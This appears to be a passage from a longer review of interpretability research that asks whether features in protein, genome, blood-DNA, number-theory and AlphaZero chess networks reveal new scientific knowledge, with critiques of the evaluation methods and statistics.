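Networks that work on proteins, DNA or top-level chess are promising places to look for quantities that nobody has named, because even experts understand this material only in part. Such quantities are unlikely to turn up in a language model, since people already understand most of what it reads and writes. When an analyst finds an unfamiliar feature in a protein, DNA or chess network, specialists may already know the structure it represents. Or the structure may be new, but simple enough to state that someone can check it with an experiment, a proof or fresh data. It is also possible that nobody can state it yet, even with the feature in front of them.

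In most published successes so far, researchers have found patterns inside the network that were already in textbooks. These findings help us understand the network, but they add nothing to what we know about proteins or chess.

### Protein features that specialists could recognise

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. For each of the model's six layers, they expanded 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They compared these features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have marked the known parts of proteins, such as sites that bind other molecules.

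Simon and Zou measured each match with an F1 score, which they adjusted because many features were much narrower than the labels. For example, one feature is active on just two amino acids in the characteristic region of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes, but the database labels the whole region, which is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature made no false detections in the test, yet its ordinary recall is only 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02. They therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raises the F1 score to 1.

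By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched a label with a score above 0.5, covering up to 143 of the 433 concepts tested. At most 46 neurons per layer scored that high, covering 15 concepts. Simon and Zou also shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the result. None of the new features matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids. This comparison therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which the automatic tests of language model features did not.

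One experiment showed that some features affect the model's predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features follow this pattern. When Simon and Zou increased these features at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. Features that only detect glycine had no such effect at a distance.

Some apparent mistakes turned out to be missing labels in the database. One feature marks a position in the Nudix box, a short pattern in certain enzymes. It was strongly active on a protein without that label, but a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in the same protein. Another feature revealed a missing label for a region called peptidase S1, which specialists had also already recorded elsewhere.

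Simon and Zou used another feature to propose where some unlabelled bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, based on the known sites in one labelled protein. They say these proposals still need validation. Of the three examples, this is the only one that might be new to specialists and the only one without an outside check.

Larger models have more recognisable features. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports matches for 233 of 476 concepts in a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion weights, compared with 72 or 95 in the version with 8 million weights, depending on the autoencoder's design. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from a model with 6 billion weights, with activations available for 6.8 billion proteins. Nobody can inspect that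 many proteins by eye, so researchers depend on databases to find the features worth examining.

### Features in a genome model

Evo 2 is a similar model for DNA, trained on 9 trillion base pairs (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one of the model's later layers. Some of its features respond to the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and others to the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts. A few respond to the helices and sheets that the resulting protein will form, although the model receives only DNA.

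Goodfire compared the features with known annotations using Simon and Zou's adjusted F1 score, but did not report in its announcement how many matched. It hopes later work will lead to discoveries of new biology, and all the features shown in the announcement have textbook names.

Feature 19746 responds to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After they smoothed the signal, its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on labelled examples of Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best existing program for finding prophages scored about 0.79.

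This is a respectable result for a feature that an autoencoder found without labels. But its performance was uneven, which nobody could have predicted from a few well-chosen examples. That is a good reason to have outsiders test such features on a large collection.

### When the score rewards rediscovery

Database labels give researchers an objective way to score features, but they penalise features that detect patterns the database has missed. Suppose a pattern occurs in 100 places and the database lists 60 of them. A feature active in all 100 places has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.6, so its F1 score is 0.75. A feature active only in the 60 listed places scores 1. The better detector gets the lower score, and it would get the same score if the 40 unlisted places were false positives. A feature for a pattern that the database doesn't list scores no better than noise.

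The same bias can affect which features researchers see. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched known concepts. This is a sensible criterion, but it would reject an autoencoder that found fewer known patterns and more unknown ones. Fewer than 20% of the features across layers had a Swiss-Prot label, and the score doesn't measure how many of the rest are meaningful.

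The databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one standard collection of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is slow. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but that were missing from the prophage list. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. Some apparent false positives were therefore probably real prophages, but counting them all as discoveries would have been wrong most of the time.

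Using more databases helps a little. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* describes a procedure that uses more than 20 annotation sources and also compares the physical structures of the places where a feature is active. A shared structure could be evidence that a feature is meaningful even if no database has a label for it.

Features without a label can also be described automatically. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how active each feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. But Claude worked partly from the database's notes on each protein, so its descriptions still used terms that biologists already use. Another training run can also produce a different dictionary, so an unlabelled feature should at least reappear in a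 second run before anyone spends months studying it in a laboratory.

### Proposals that need a new experiment

A feature can suggest what to test even when no database contains the answer. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, present protein features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* gives an example from nanobodies, small antibody fragments that vary in how much heat they withstand. Features associated with high melting temperatures picked out amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies and others that nobody had characterised. An experimenter could replace one of the new candidates and measure whether the protein melts at a lower temperature. The researchers had to interpret the features by hand.

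Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from a 2026 collaboration with the company Prima Mente, tests a proposal on new patients. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that takes as input DNA fragments found in blood and their methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A classifier on top of Pleiades learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

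Previous research had linked the disease to methylation, so the researchers expected the model to rely mainly on methylation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragment. The researchers compared the features with quantities measurable from the fragments, not with a database of annotations.

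Fragment length also formed a U-shaped curve in the model's activations. The curvature changed at lengths with a known meaning, such as 167 base pairs, which is roughly the length of DNA wrapped around one protein spool in a cell's nucleus plus a short linker. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, so only their use for Alzheimer's disease was proposed as new.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 candidates in all. They kept the 11 that were consistently useful in the training data and fitted a simple classifier to them. Then they applied it, and similar classifiers based on older ideas, to 25 people from a different study:

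| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result for fragment length is encouraging because the second group differed in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. But 25 people is a very small sample, and the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation. The combined classifier did no better than chance on a Parkinson's disease data set (0.51). Goodfire interprets this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, although a classifier can also fail on new data because a laboratory handled the samples differently.

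Goodfire describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage". The researchers could have measured fragment lengths without a neural network, but the analysis gave them a reason to try that before many other things.

### Rules that someone can prove

Mathematics has a stricter outside check, because a proof settles whether a proposed rule is true, however it was found. Kyu-Hwan Lee and other number theorists have trained classifiers on number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with the solutions of an equation. The classifiers predict a property of each field, such as its symmetry group, from a list of whole numbers. Kyu-Hwan Lee and Seewoo Lee examined decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of simple tests to the list, and used the patterns they found to prove new criteria for identifying the group.

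Number fields with exactly four symmetries give a small example of such a criterion. Either one symmetry generates the other three by repetition, as a quarter turn does, or every symmetry undoes itself. One of the whole numbers on the list is the number of the field's ideals (certain sets of its numbers) of size p², where p is a prime. This number is never zero if every symmetry undoes itself, but it is zero for about half of all primes if one symmetry generates the rest, so a single zero proves that the field is of the second kind, with one generating symmetry.

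A number theorist can prove this rule in a few lines from standard theory, but has to think of it first. A classifier that keeps checking for zeros at the squares of primes strongly hints at it. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier, so it would still hold if the classifier turned out to work differently.

Lee's classifiers were trained to predict the property the mathematicians wanted to understand. Kvinge and colleagues asked whether a network learns useful mathematics beyond its task. They tested whether networks trained on group operations had learned about commutativity, subgroups and the identity element, and the results were mixed.

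The evidence for commutativity was modest. During training on addition modulo 100, a network's answers to a + b and b + a came to agree sooner than its answers to other pairs of sums with the same result. When the researchers left one number out of training entirely, the network's answers to a + b and b + a for sums with that number still agreed more often than chance, but not reliably.

For some subgroups, a simple classifier could detect from the network's activations whether both inputs belonged to the subgroup. This is less impressive in a plain MLP, where a classifier can get the same information directly from the inputs. The networks did worse with the identity element, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. For addition, the identity is 0, and a person who has never seen the symbol g still knows that g + 0 is g. None of the networks could reliably do this for an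 element left out of training. Kvinge and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had never learned the concept or their tests had missed it.

The tests depended on knowing these ideas in advance. To train a classifier for subgroup membership, a researcher must already know which elements belong to the subgroup. A set of 100 elements has about 10³⁰ subsets, so a researcher who had never heard of subgroups could not try them all.

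### Searching AlphaZero for unknown concepts

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure tries possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many concepts from human chess in the network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

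They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer, and used AlphaZero's own preferences in place of labels. From a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and worse lines that it rejects. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The method looks for the v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfies

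v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A list of zeros also satisfies this condition, so a working version needs a minimum margin. When a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

A simple example has a layer with three neurons and lines of two moves. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are 2, 1 and −1 after the first move, and 1, −0.5 and 0.5 after the second. Only the first neuron is more active in the preferred line both times. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which uses that neuron alone. Schut and colleagues added more rejected lines, branching off at later moves, to exclude directions that fit by accident.

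This search needs no chess vocabulary, but it assumes that each concept is a single direction. It is also biased toward directions that involve few neurons, so it treats the neuron basis as special. It looks for only one concept behind each plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that don't fit these assumptions.

To decide where to look for new concepts, the researchers ran 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. For the raw inputs, the counts were nearly equal (728 and 730). The difference in the late layer is only a rough sign of new concepts, because the count gives very faint and strong directions equal weight. To find difficult concepts, the researchers also restricted the search to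 positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the directions they could teach to another network. For each direction, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan satisfied the inequalities. The student was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

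Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through the examples, they played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of its original training. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.

They then tested novelty by trying to rebuild v from the k main directions in the activations for human games, and separately from the k main directions for AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

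A concept is "novel" by this test if the network's activations on a sample of human games represent it poorly. But grandmasters may know a concept and seldom get the chance to use it, or reject it for good practical reasons. The test cannot distinguish these cases from ones where grandmasters don't know the concept.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also checked the search method on strategic themes that people had already labelled. They report that pushing the activations along a theme's direction made the network solve more puzzles on that theme. Directions that fitted the labelled data better had a larger effect.

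### Four grandmasters

In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the lines AlphaZero chose for those puzzles and chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
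|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give its standard error as 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept is treated as a separate observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then still more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

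A more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters. When they taught the student networks, they used random positions as a comparison. The equivalent here would have been a second group of players who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. Without one, we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just came to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the last phase the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

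In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn move weakened Black's king. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

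Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they concede that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They also measured how the direction relates to known concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But they point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words refer to existing concepts.

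This is the best example so far of a structure that nobody can yet state. A network can learn it from examples, and perhaps people can too, but nobody has a formula for it like the one for adding on a clock face. The study also doesn't explain how AlphaZero calculates the quantity along v, so it has identified a possible concept without reverse engineering the mechanism.

### Interpreting the model or the world

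*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) raises a general objection to using interpretability for scientific discovery. Interpretability explains a model, and the model may predict the world well without containing the mechanism that scientists want to know.

Posner and colleagues cite models of gene activity in single cells. An analysis of the attention patterns in these models found circuits that reflect which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes control which. The models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. Posner and colleagues also cite networks trained on the orbits of planets. These networks predicted the trajectories accurately, but researchers who probed them did not find Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that training must encourage a network to organise its knowledge around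 reusable mechanisms, because no later analysis can extract a mechanism that the network never learned.

Casper's second network, which may never have learned the formula behind its labels, had the same limitation. Likewise, a perfect explanation of a network that predicts orbits might describe a complicated method that doesn't use gravity.

Researchers can still check what a model has learned against the world if their analysis leads to a claim that can be stated without mentioning the model. One such claim is that fragment lengths differ in people with Alzheimer's disease, which the researchers tested with a simple classifier that did not use Pleiades. The missing Nudix label is another, since InterPro's record does not depend on ESM-2. These tests could have exposed something false that the model had learned. The gap between model and world is smaller in chess, because the rules define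 everything relevant and anyone can play on from a position to see whether a plan works.

However, the test has to match the claim. Goodfire warns of an "interpretability-to-biology gap". Fragment length might predict the disease because it reflects the disease process, or because it correlates with something else, such as how the samples were collected. If it also predicts the disease in a second group of patients, a coincidence is less likely, and that would be enough to justify a larger trial of the blood test. Showing what the disease does to DNA would still take experiments on cells.
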